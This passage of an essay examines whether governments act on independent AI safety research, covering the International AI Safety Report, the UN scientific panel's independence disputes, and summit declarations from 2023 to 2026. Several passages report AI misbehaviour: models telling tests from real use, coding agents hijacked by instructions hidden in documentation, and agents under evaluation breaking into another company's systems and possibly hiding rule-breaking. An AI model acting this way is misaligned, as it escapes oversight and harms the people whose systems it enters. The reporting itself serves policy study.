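# Do Governments Act on Independent AI Safety Science?

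## What does it mean for a government to act on AI safety science?

AI safety science is research on the capabilities and risks of AI systems and on the safeguards meant to contain those risks. Governments draw on it by commissioning scientific assessments, in which experts review existing research and state what is known, disputed and unknown. World leaders requested one such assessment, the *International AI Safety Report*, at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote its second edition with guidance from more than 100 experts. Several governments also run testing institutes, which are public bodies that evaluate AI models. Examples include the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. Much of this work concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models about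 as capable as the best that exist at the time.

It is easy to show that governments receive this research but harder to show that they act on it. This is partly because "acting" can mean anything from mentioning the research in a speech to imposing a fine, and partly because a government may do what researchers advise for unrelated reasons.

### Who produces the research

Universities, non-profits, government institutes and the AI developers themselves all publish safety research. For example, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) gathered papers from developers including Anthropic, Google and Meta; non-profits such as METR, Redwood Research and Palisade Research; academic groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI; and the UK's AI Security Institute.

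*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,178 papers on safety and reliability that five large AI companies and six US universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. The universities produced 795 of these papers and the companies 383, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the six universities. Only 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers dealt with high-stakes uses and effects such as medicine, finance, persuasion or misinformation.

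*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* gives a broader count, covering all 55,794 papers that three major machine-learning conferences accepted from 2019 onwards. A language model classed 2,328 of them as AI safety, based on their titles and abstracts. Their share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, with one of the three conferences still to come. The largest topic was interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, with 657 papers. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities had 55, policy and governance 26, and biological risk 3. Officials who want to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon will therefore find little in conference proceedings. Much safety work appears instead in reports, preprints and blog posts, which the count leaves out and which have often had no formal peer review.

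The groups also overlap. In the same count, Google DeepMind staff led 42 safety papers but appeared as authors on 107, and one philanthropic funder, Open Philanthropy, was credited in 120. Developers sometimes evaluate one another's systems, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

### What "independent" can mean

Independent AI safety science is research whose conclusions neither developers nor governments control. In practice, researchers may take no company money, have access and publish without company control, or work without government direction. Few are independent in all three ways.

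Money is the most familiar concern. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts prepared for the state, treats the absence of commercial and contractual ties to developers as a distinctive strength of outside evaluation. But outside evaluations of frontier models typically take place because a company has agreed to them or has commissioned and paid for them, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). Researchers who refuse company money have less to spend, and *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) warns that independent researchers who study technology platforms will never match the companies' resources.

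Control over access can matter as much as money. Evaluators need a company's permission to test an unreleased model, and the company can decide how much they see and for how long. Strauss and colleagues note that academic partnerships often require corporate approval before publication. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a "safe harbor", a legal protection for people who probe AI models in the public interest. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding outside evaluators in their companies with privileges like those of employees. Kalkar and colleagues do not welcome these terms or the trend toward closer arrangements, and they point to tensions that have already arisen over what the evaluators may publish. Better access may well produce better findings, but it leaves the evaluators dependent on the company for future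 access.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, propose a stricter test, under which independent evaluators must be able to choose their methods, interpret the results and communicate them without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and model access. They must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep doing so over time. Many participants in evaluation fall short of that standard. In a 2025 joint exercise by several national institutes, for example, Kenyan staff built test tasks on fraud and phishing and translated data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and the UK led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. Formal standards call for independent review but, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), provide limited guidance on how to secure it.

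A testing institute may be independent of companies and still answer to a minister, who can set its priorities or cut its budget. The *International AI Safety Report* has a secretariat run partly by a UK government institute, but its writers had full discretion over its content. When UN member states negotiated a scientific panel on AI, they widely agreed that it should be free of influence from big technology firms but argued over how independent of governments it should be. Tony Oweke, who took part in the talks for a bloc of developing countries, describes this in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). Assessing a claim of independence therefore requires knowing whom the researchers are independent of, and in which decisions.

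### Three kinds of research use

Weiss's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979) distinguished seven ways of thinking about how officials use research. Later scholars commonly work with three kinds of use. *Looking both ways*, a review of methods for measuring the influence of research on policy, defines these in similar terms.

Instrumental use means that a finding directly changes a particular decision. For example, a ministry might drop a plan to use a chatbot in a public service because a testing institute showed that users could easily bypass the chatbot's safeguards.

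Research is used conceptually when it changes how officials understand a problem without settling any one decision. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. An official who accepts this finding may put less trust in a test that finds no problems, even though no rule has changed.

In symbolic use, officials cite research to justify a decision they have already made or to put off making one. A government that does not want to regulate might, for example, point to disagreement among AI experts and commission another study.

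Many researchers hope for instrumental use, but Weiss thought it uncommon. AcaWiki's summary of Weiss's 1979 paper, *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, lists the conditions under which a commissioned study can decide a policy. Officials must face a well-defined decision and have the authority to make it. The outcome must depend at least partly on information, and somebody must have identified which information. The research must fit the circumstances of the choice, give a clear and well-supported answer that does not run against strong political interests, and reach the officials in a form they understand while they are still deciding. Weiss believed that most social research works instead through a slow "enlightenment", in which its ideas spread among informed people. Wrong generalisations also spread this way, along with sound ones.

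Some evidence from other fields supports this view. *Looking for interaction* found that Dutch local health officials used research conceptually more often than in other ways. Instrumental and symbolic use both increased when officials took part in the research process. If the same holds for AI, testing institutes inside government could lead officials to base more decisions on findings, but also to cite findings more often as cover.

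These kinds of use are difficult to tell apart from outside, because whether use is symbolic depends on officials' intent, which they may not admit or even be aware of. Symbolic use can still have value. According to Weiss, research has a better chance of affecting the outcome when political partisans are willing to fight for it.

### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

Which advice officials take up depends on more than scientific quality. David Cash and colleagues argued in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) that advice is more likely to be effective when it is credible, relevant to the decision ("salient") and legitimate at once. They drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, mostly in fields far from computing. A companion paper by Cash, Clark and colleagues, *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), explains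 the terms further.

Information is credible to an audience that believes it meets scientific and technical standards. Few officials can check an AI evaluation themselves, so they tend to judge it by who took part, how the work was organised, and whether the organisation has been right before. People who dislike an assessment's implications can attack its credibility by pointing to uncertainty and disagreement among experts.

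A finding is relevant if it bears on a choice that a decision-maker faces. Farmers need to know when the rains will come as well as how much rain to expect. Cash and colleagues give the Global Biodiversity Assessment as an example of failure. Its main audience, the parties to the international convention on biodiversity, had little interest in the questions it addressed and largely ignored it. A finding on the right subject can also come too early or too late to be relevant.

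Legitimacy means that the audience regards the process as fair and respectful of its interests. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), participants from developing countries complained that it included too few scientists and perspectives from those countries. To avoid that complaint, the *International AI Safety Report* has an advisory panel that includes nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations.

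An assessment can fail if it falls short on any one of the three, and improving one can damage another. Closer contact with officials helps researchers ask useful questions, but it may also make the answers look political. AI assessments face a similar trade-off between speed and review. IPCC assessments take six to seven years, which allows for extensive review, whereas the UN's AI panel must report annually to keep up with the technology.

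These qualities also depend on the audience. Oliver and Pearce, in *Under what conditions is science considered relevant and authoritative in policymaking?*, stress that perceived credibility, relevance and legitimacy determine whether science is used. In the US, for example, the Biden administration committed federal agencies in 2021 to decisions based on the best available science. The Trump administration later withdrew that memorandum and ordered agencies to follow "gold standard science", which emphasizes reproducibility and transparency. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, see a common logic in the two directives because both base policy on evidence, but the directives leave open whose evidence counts.

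### The evidence dilemma

AI makes it unusually hard to deliver credible evidence while it is still relevant. AI systems gain capabilities rapidly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or even harmful measures, but those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

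Part of the difficulty is that developers cannot always predict what a new model will do, and performance in tests before release does not reliably predict behaviour in use. In one study that the assessment describes, researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. But their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of more reliable models, so an official who saw only the scores would have had no warning of the errors.

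The rest of the difficulty is that developers keep to themselves much of the information about what data they used, what went wrong during development and how their models performed in internal tests. They also have internal models that are more capable than the public ones. Outsiders can rarely repeat the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Assessments also become outdated quickly. The February 2026 edition considered evidence published before December 2025. By November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues had listed several recent breaches by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision, including the hacking of government data.

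The dilemma means that inaction does not by itself show indifference to science, because a government may have read the research carefully and found it inconclusive. Early action may also be guided by fear or electoral advantage. People disagree about how much proof a government should require. Governments can begin to address the dilemma before the science is settled through evidence-seeking policies, whose main purpose is to produce information. Examples include incident reporting, disclosure duties and access for researchers. Several jurisdictions have introduced transparency and incident-reporting frameworks, though Bengio and colleagues consider them too recent to know how useful they will be.

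### A five-step scale

Scholars have tried to grade research use as well as classify it. *Knowledge in process?*, a study of epidemiology and local health policy, describes a seven-stage scale that Knott and Wildavsky proposed in 1980. The scale runs from officials receiving research to implementation and impact, and each higher stage counts as better use. Outsiders cannot observe several of the lower stages because they take place in officials' minds. A shorter scale based on public records is more practical for AI policy.

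| Step | What has happened | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Received | Officials have the finding | A delivered report, a briefing, a consultation response |
| 2. Cited | Officials refer to it in a document or speech | The reference |
| 3. Shapes a proposal | The finding changes a bill, draft rule or negotiating text | Successive drafts, statements by the drafters |
| 4. Adopted | A binding or voluntary measure includes the change | The final text and its legal force |
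| 5. Enforced | An authority or outside body checks compliance and responds to breaches | Inspections, penalties, published results |

Researchers have argued for years that outsiders should check developers' safety claims. US lawmakers have recently taken up the idea of having governments license expert bodies, called independent verification organisations, to do this. Kalkar and colleagues survey the bills. The federal FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require large developers to undergo such an assessment every six months. It is still a proposal, so it belongs at step three. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, is at step four, but it is voluntary. It sets up a way for organisations to qualify as verifiers without requiring developers to use one. Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law is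 binding, but it cannot yet count as enforced because the audits begin in 2028.

The scale mostly misses conceptual use, which may leave no citation. It also counts symbolic use, which can easily reach step two and sometimes step four, if a government adopts a weak measure to prevent a stronger one. Progress can be reversed, as happened to the Biden memorandum on science.

### The problem of attribution

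A government may have reasons unrelated to the science for doing what scientists recommended. Kalkar and colleagues, for example, describe the verification laws as gaining support amid growing public demand, and cite a 2026 poll in which 86% of Americans favoured mandatory independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. Such demand would have given legislators a reason to vote for audits even if they had never read a technical paper.

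Research on US federal rulemaking shows how little one can infer from documents alone about who influenced a rule. Agencies must invite public comments on proposed rules and consider them before issuing a final version. In a review of this literature, Tran and colleagues repeat a warning from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter that a match between a rule and one group's preferences does not establish that the group captured the regulator. Likewise, a match between a rule and scientists' advice does not establish that the scientists influenced it. Citations are not reliable evidence of influence either. Love studied 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record that will stand up in court.

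Stronger evidence of influence would be a provision that appeared only after a finding, that matched the finding in some specific detail, and that officials had previously opposed or never considered. Testimony from the people who drafted the text also helps, though they may benefit from appearing to be led by science. Even then, it is rarely possible to say what the government would have done without the research. It is also possible to underestimate influence, because a rule may not mention a finding that changed how officials thought about AI years before they wrote it.

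Tran and colleagues distinguish "issue advocates", who use evidence to narrow the options towards a policy they support, from "honest brokers", who use it to broaden them. An advocate's recommendation combines findings with a judgement about what matters, and a government can accept the findings but reject the judgement.

A government that accepts the science may be right to choose a policy that researchers would not, because science does not settle which risks are acceptable. For example, Bengio and colleagues say that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, bring significant research and commercial benefits, especially to people and organisations with fewer resources, but that developers cannot recall them after release and their safeguards are easier to remove. Two governments could agree with all of this and still adopt opposite policies, one because it fears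 misuse and the other because it fears dependence on a few foreign companies. The *International AI Safety Report* makes no policy recommendations, and Kalkar and colleagues likewise want lawmakers, rather than evaluators, to decide which risks call for regulation. A government that permits open-weight release after weighing the risk of misuse has used the research, even if many of the researchers would have chosen differently, whereas one that permits it by denying that anyone can remove the safeguards has rejected the finding.

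## Who writes the international assessments of AI risk, and how independent are they?

Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models themselves, according to the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). Their officials depend on others to review the research. Internationally, two groups of experts do this: the UN panel and the team that writes the *International AI Safety Report*. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, chairs the report and co-chairs the panel.

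Neither group needs government approval to publish a finding, so both can work much faster than the IPCC, whose summaries governments must approve. But this also means their authority depends largely on how they choose members, handle conflicts of interest and select evidence.

### How the International AI Safety Report is made

After the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, Bengio's team published an interim version of the report in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Because the field was changing too quickly for a yearly report, the team also issued two shorter "Key Updates", on capabilities in October 2025 and on safeguards in November 2025.

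The second edition took about a year, starting with planning in February 2025. A team of more than 30 people wrote the text under Bengio, two lead writers and three chapter leads. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. The team then sent a consolidated draft to its advisory panel, to a group of senior researchers, and to companies and civil society organisations. Bengio and colleagues say the writers considered all this feedback and incorporated it "where appropriate".

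Governments take part in the process mainly through the advisory panel. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated its members. The countries include China but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. Members may give technical feedback but cannot veto any of the text, for which Bengio has final responsibility.

The report makes no policy recommendations. For example, it describes how developers test models and what the tests can miss, but does not advise governments to require any particular test. This probably makes it easier for countries with very different AI policies to take part, though it leaves officials to work out their options.

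The team also decides what to leave out. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects as well as more extreme dangers. After consultation, the team narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It did this partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work. Officials who want evidence about discrimination by hiring software, for example, now need another source.

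### What the 2026 edition found

The evidence was strongest on capabilities, which researchers can measure directly. AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. Leading systems reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad. They still failed at some tasks that seem easier, such as counting the objects in an image. Bengio and colleagues were much less sure about the future. They thought progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically.

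Evidence on biological weapons was more limited. In 2025, several companies released models with added safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. That result justifies caution, but it does not show that a novice using one of these models would succeed, or how much the model would raise the chance of success.

Researchers had documented many cases of criminals using AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images, but had little systematic data on how common or severe these harms were. Evidence was also growing that criminals and state-associated groups used AI in cyberattacks. That evidence came from security analyses by AI companies, which can see how people use their models in a way that outsiders cannot.

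### How the UN panel works

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus on 26 August 2025, through resolution 79/325. The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum where the panel presents its annual report to governments. The panel's *FAQ* describes how the UN chose the members. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied during a five-week open call. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed all 40 to three-year terms in February 2026. Guterres had to consider expertise, discipline, gender and geography, as well as nominations from governments. No country may have more than two members.

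The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. It then had about three months to write a report for the Global Dialogue in July. Members met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. On 1 July they published a "preliminary" report, which they describe as a foundation for wider consultation with outside experts. The *International AI Safety Report*, by contrast, goes through its main outside review before publication.

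The panel covers more than Bengio's other team does. It considers the benefits of AI as well as the risks, along with economics, human rights, culture and child safety. But the resolution excludes military uses, so the panel does not assess autonomous weapons. Like the *International AI Safety Report*, the panel's reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it.

### What the UN panel has reported

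The panel's central warning, given on the *Preliminary Report* page of its website, is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. Part of the problem is that once models nearly always pass a test, it can no longer separate a very capable model from a better one. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Companies also design most of the safety evaluations of their own models. Apart from some disclosures that the law requires, government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share.

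The panel considers AI agents a "step change" for governance because they act in the world, often without a person checking each action. It found no scientific guarantee that agents will follow their instructions, and growing evidence of cases where they had not. Outsiders can also hijack agents. In one study, attackers got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts by hiding instructions in documentation and code the agents would read.

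Much of the report concerns inequality between countries. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China had 15%. Private companies produced 91% of that year's notable models. Most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages are used little or not at all in AI development and testing, which can be dangerous in medicine. In work on Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

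The evidence on how AI affects jobs is conflicting. Employment among US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel takes the contrast as evidence that institutions shape AI's effects, but the US figure covers only young workers, which may explain part of the difference. The panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions about the labour market or about biological and chemical misuse. On misuse, studies show that AI is lowering the expertise an attacker needs, but the extent of the risk remains poorly understood.

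In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, on an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a press release about the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel said the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It was more concerned that current training methods can give agents goals of their own, and that such agents may deliberately break safety rules and hide what they have done. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat the uncertainty as a sign that such systems will stay controllable.

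A real incident is better evidence than a laboratory test that such behaviour can occur outside artificial conditions. One incident cannot show how often such behaviour will occur, though the panel presented it alongside wider research on misaligned agents. Without an approval procedure, the panel was able to publish the brief within months of the incident, but the brief was checked less thoroughly. The panel released it as an unedited advance version, and Tony Oweke notes in the Council on Foreign Relations article on the panel that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

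### Comparison with the climate and biodiversity panels

The UN panel can be compared with two older bodies, the IPCC and the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which assesses research on nature for governments. In both, scientists assess the evidence and draft the reports, but governments have a formal role at the beginning and end of the process.

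| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI | IPCC | IPBES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the questions | Chair and writers, within the Bletchley mandate | Panel members, within the General Assembly's mandate | Governments help define them | Governments help define them |
| Who approves the summary | Chair has final responsibility | Panel members | Governments, line by line | Governments |
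| Length of a cycle | About a year, with updates in between | One year, with briefs in between | Six to seven years | Three years |

Governments share responsibility for findings they approve. A government whose delegates have agreed to every line of a climate summary cannot easily dispute it at the next negotiation. It has also had to read the summary closely, which it might not do with a report that experts wrote without needing its approval.

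Negotiating a text to secure this commitment takes time, and governments can press for weaker wording of findings they dislike. Oweke reports that approval at the IPCC has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. An AI assessment published in 2026 on the IPCC's timetable would have begun around 2020, at least two years before ChatGPT's release. Its writers would have chosen their questions without knowing about most of the systems that officials now need to understand.

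The UN's member states disagreed over how much of this model to copy. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted governments to have a bigger role in nominating experts and a limited channel for guiding the panel's administration and governance. Richer countries strongly opposed giving governments any channel to influence the panel. The resolution they agreed on was vague and did not say how the panel should make its rules. The AI panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write their own rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval, whereas a plenary of all member states decides these rules at the IPCC and IPBES.

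Giving up line-by-line approval seems the right choice for AI, because a finding that arrives six years late is of little use however many governments endorse it. Governments could still agree on the questions and leave the answers to the scientists, or comment on drafts without a veto, as the nominees to the *International AI Safety Report* do. The UN panel has left some room for this by offering to take on new tasks that member states set. That would make its work more relevant to them, though a government could also use such requests to steer the panel away from awkward subjects.

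### Ties to companies, governments and donors

No writer of the *International AI Safety Report* lists a frontier developer as an employer, and most work at universities, think tanks and non-profits. But Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among 18 industry organisations that reviewed the 2026 edition. Companies can use a review to correct mistakes about systems that only they know well, but also to argue for gentler treatment. The report names its reviewers, but the list does not show which comments changed the text.

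The report also has ties to the UK government in particular. Staff of the UK's AI Security Institute run the secretariat with Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, and the British Crown owns the copyright. The AI Security Institute's research is also part of the literature that the writers review. The writers' full discretion over the content is the main protection against any pressure from these ties.

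The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI includes employees of Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, according to its *Panel Members* page. Oweke counts four of the forty members as working mainly for large US technology firms, and questions whether the panel can stay free of those firms' influence. The rules for the EU's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025) are stricter. During their term, experts may not be employees of an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

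People inside the companies know how developers build and test frontier models, which is a reason to include them. Four members cannot outvote thirty-six, but a panel that works by broad consensus rarely needs to vote, and a few members with inside knowledge may have extra influence when it discusses their industry.

Some members also have roles close to their governments. One chairs the expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. Another chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission and is a managing director at Sberbank, a state-controlled bank. All members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to accept instructions from any government or other source. That promise rules out taking direct orders, but it does less to limit the influence of wanting to stay on good terms with an employer or a ministry.

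When the General Assembly appointed the members, Guterres said the panel would provide "rigorous, independent scientific insight" (Euronews, 2026). Five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden object in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum et al., 2026) that the panel has not yet shown this. They point out that the preliminary report contains no declarations of members' interests. Members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict, but disclosing them is different from making them public. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The IPCC keeps them confidential but has a standing committee to review them.

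Tucker and colleagues are equally dissatisfied with what the panel discloses about its funding. It names its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with origins in technology wealth, but does not say how much each gave or on what conditions. The researchers stress that none of this is evidence of capture. They want the panel to publish full declarations, set up a conflict-of-interest committee and require members to step aside where necessary. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism does not come from an opponent of the idea.

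In September, the journalist Nafeez Ahmed (2026) made a more serious allegation. He reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Such ties would not prove that anyone altered a finding. Four days before the article appeared, the panel had published its brief on OpenAI's agents, which was unflattering to the company. But the allegation is harder to assess or answer while members' declarations stay private.

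The panel's independence from the UN is also incomplete. Member states wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical help, and Oweke says they were unwilling to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. That office now coordinates it. Nine staff members of UN bodies served as rapporteurs for the preliminary report, although the editing and drafting staff answered to the panel on content.

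In two places the report comes close to promoting the UN's own plans. The panel calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between developers, governments and scientists, and says that a global AI fund proposed by Guterres "may help" countries pool resources. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration but UN's Vision Entrenches It*, an article in Tech Policy Press, disputes the fund's value as a response to AI concentration, because a country's own data centres may still rely on Nvidia chips and American cloud services. The panel's wording is cautious, but a scientific panel has no special authority on the political choice of whether the UN should host a forum or run a fund.

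### Evidence and framing

The two assessments are not fully separate, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than readers may assume. Besides Bengio, the UN panel members Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf also worked on the *International AI Safety Report*, as senior advisers. The panel cites that report repeatedly, including for the evidence dilemma and for the claim that assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill. On these points the panel endorses an earlier review of the evidence more than it adds a new one.

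Tucker and colleagues say the panel contradicts itself by warning against relying on developers' assessments of themselves while basing many of its own claims about capabilities on research by developers or organisations close to them. This criticism is only partly fair, because the panel's figures on the length of tasks AI agents can complete come from METR, a non-profit, and its benchmark scores come largely from Epoch AI, a research group. The criticism applies better to the panel's statement that developers reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code, because outsiders cannot easily check that figure.

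The same critics say the panel smoothed over disagreements, although its mandate is to document them. The members affirm "broad" agreement and add that nobody has to endorse every point, but readers do not learn who disagreed about what. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, the report's true value is its consensus, because experts from many countries and disciplines reached it in a very short time. Agreement across so many countries is an achievement, but its scientific weight depends on whether the evidence persuaded the members or they settled on wording vague enough for all of them to accept. Only a record of the discussion could show which of these happened.

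Tucker and colleagues also ask why the panel gives so much prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and suggest that its priorities resemble the research interests of some well-known members. Yet only two of the eight main findings deal chiefly with the capabilities and control of advanced systems. The other six cover topics such as market concentration, unequal access, misinformation and human rights. It is still reasonable for Tucker and colleagues to ask how the panel ranked its topics, because the report comes with no explanation.

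Another objection is that the panel's definition of AI leaves out human choices. The writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) compares it with earlier official definitions in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*. In 2019 the OECD described AI as a system that works towards "human-defined objectives" and that people design to operate with some degree of autonomy. The OECD dropped both references to people in 2023, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 restored only the reference to design. The UN panel mentions neither. It defines AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act", and says that modern ones learn from "experience represented by data".

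Salvaggio argues that this language makes AI seem to come from nowhere and draws attention away from the companies that decide what to build. He links it to Bengio's warnings about existential risk, which he considers free advertising for the industry because they make its products sound immensely powerful. Policymakers who adopt the definition may then ask how to control the machine when they should ask who is responsible for it.

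Salvaggio acknowledges that the panel elsewhere attributes harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions". The panel also says that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release, and calls AI persuasion "engineered, not inevitable". So the report as a whole does not erase human responsibility. A warning about uncontrollable systems need not excuse their makers either. The September brief describes agents that adopt goals of their own, but attributes this to the way people train them.

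The objection to the definition itself is stronger, because legislators can adopt a definition without the rest of the report. The EU based much of its legal definition on the OECD's wording. If legislators borrowed the UN panel's definition in the same way, they would leave out the report's passages on company decisions.

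## What have summits and the United Nations done with the assessments?

At six international meetings between 2023 and 2026, governments could respond to the scientific assessments or, at the first, request one. None of the meetings produced a rule that binds developers or governments. The table shows how far each assessment got on the five-step scale.

| Meeting | Latest assessment | What governments did with it | Step |
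|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | None yet | Requested the first one | – |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Interim *International AI Safety Report* | Named it and said they intended such assessments to guide policy | 2 |
| Paris, February 2025 | First full edition | Left it out of their joint statement | 1 |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Second edition | Left it out of their declaration | 1 |
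| Geneva, July 2026 | UN panel's preliminary report | Received it for discussion | 1 |
| UN Security Council, September 2026 | UN panel's brief on OpenAI's agents | Heard the panel's co-chair; some ministers made similar points | 1 to 2 |

### Bletchley and Seoul

No international assessment of AI risk existed when governments met at Bletchley Park. The UK government published *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), in which 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and systems that might not follow human intentions. Governments had therefore accepted that a catastrophe was possible before the later reports were written, so they did not accept it because of those reports.

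The declaration's clearest promises were to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to support an international research network. Governments also agreed to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, though each country could take its own approach. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that ten of the countries, the EU and several leading developers also backed cooperation on testing models. China was not part of that group.

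The interim report came out shortly before the Seoul summit, and governments responded to it more directly than to any later edition. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024) reproduces the three texts they agreed. Leaders of ten countries and the EU named the *International AI Safety Report* and said that, where appropriate, they intended such assessments to guide their policies and bring them closer together. They also agreed to link their new testing institutes in a network. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU noted the interim report and looked forward to the final one. China did not sign the ministers' statement.

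On the evidence dilemma, the ministers wanted more data on some risks but also saw a need for "empirically grounded, proactive measures" against the most severe ones. They said a model could pose such risks if it could meaningfully help someone make chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight through deception or by copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which the danger would be severe without safeguards, and they hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris. Such proposals would have taken the process to step three.

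### Paris and New Delhi

The first full edition appeared in January 2025, and governments met in Paris the following month. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety, but it does not mention the new report or contain any risk thresholds. Developers had promised in Seoul to set their own thresholds, and at the international level governments left that task to them.

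Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed the summit statement, but the United States and the UK did not, according to Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025). The US vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The UK government thought the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Because governments refuse for such different reasons, a refusal to sign is a poor measure of whether a government takes the risks seriously.

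A year later in New Delhi, far more governments agreed on a declaration. Bhavsar (2026), in *AI Impact Summit 2026*, counted 88 endorsements from countries and international organisations, including the United States, China, the EU and the UK. The count later reached 91, according to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* had come out earlier that month, but the declaration does not take up its findings. One of the declaration's seven pillars concerns secure and trusted AI, and the others cover matters such as access to AI resources, economic growth, science and skills. The principles are voluntary (CADE, *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, 2026), which helps to explain how countries with such different policies could all endorse them.

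### Why safety lost prominence

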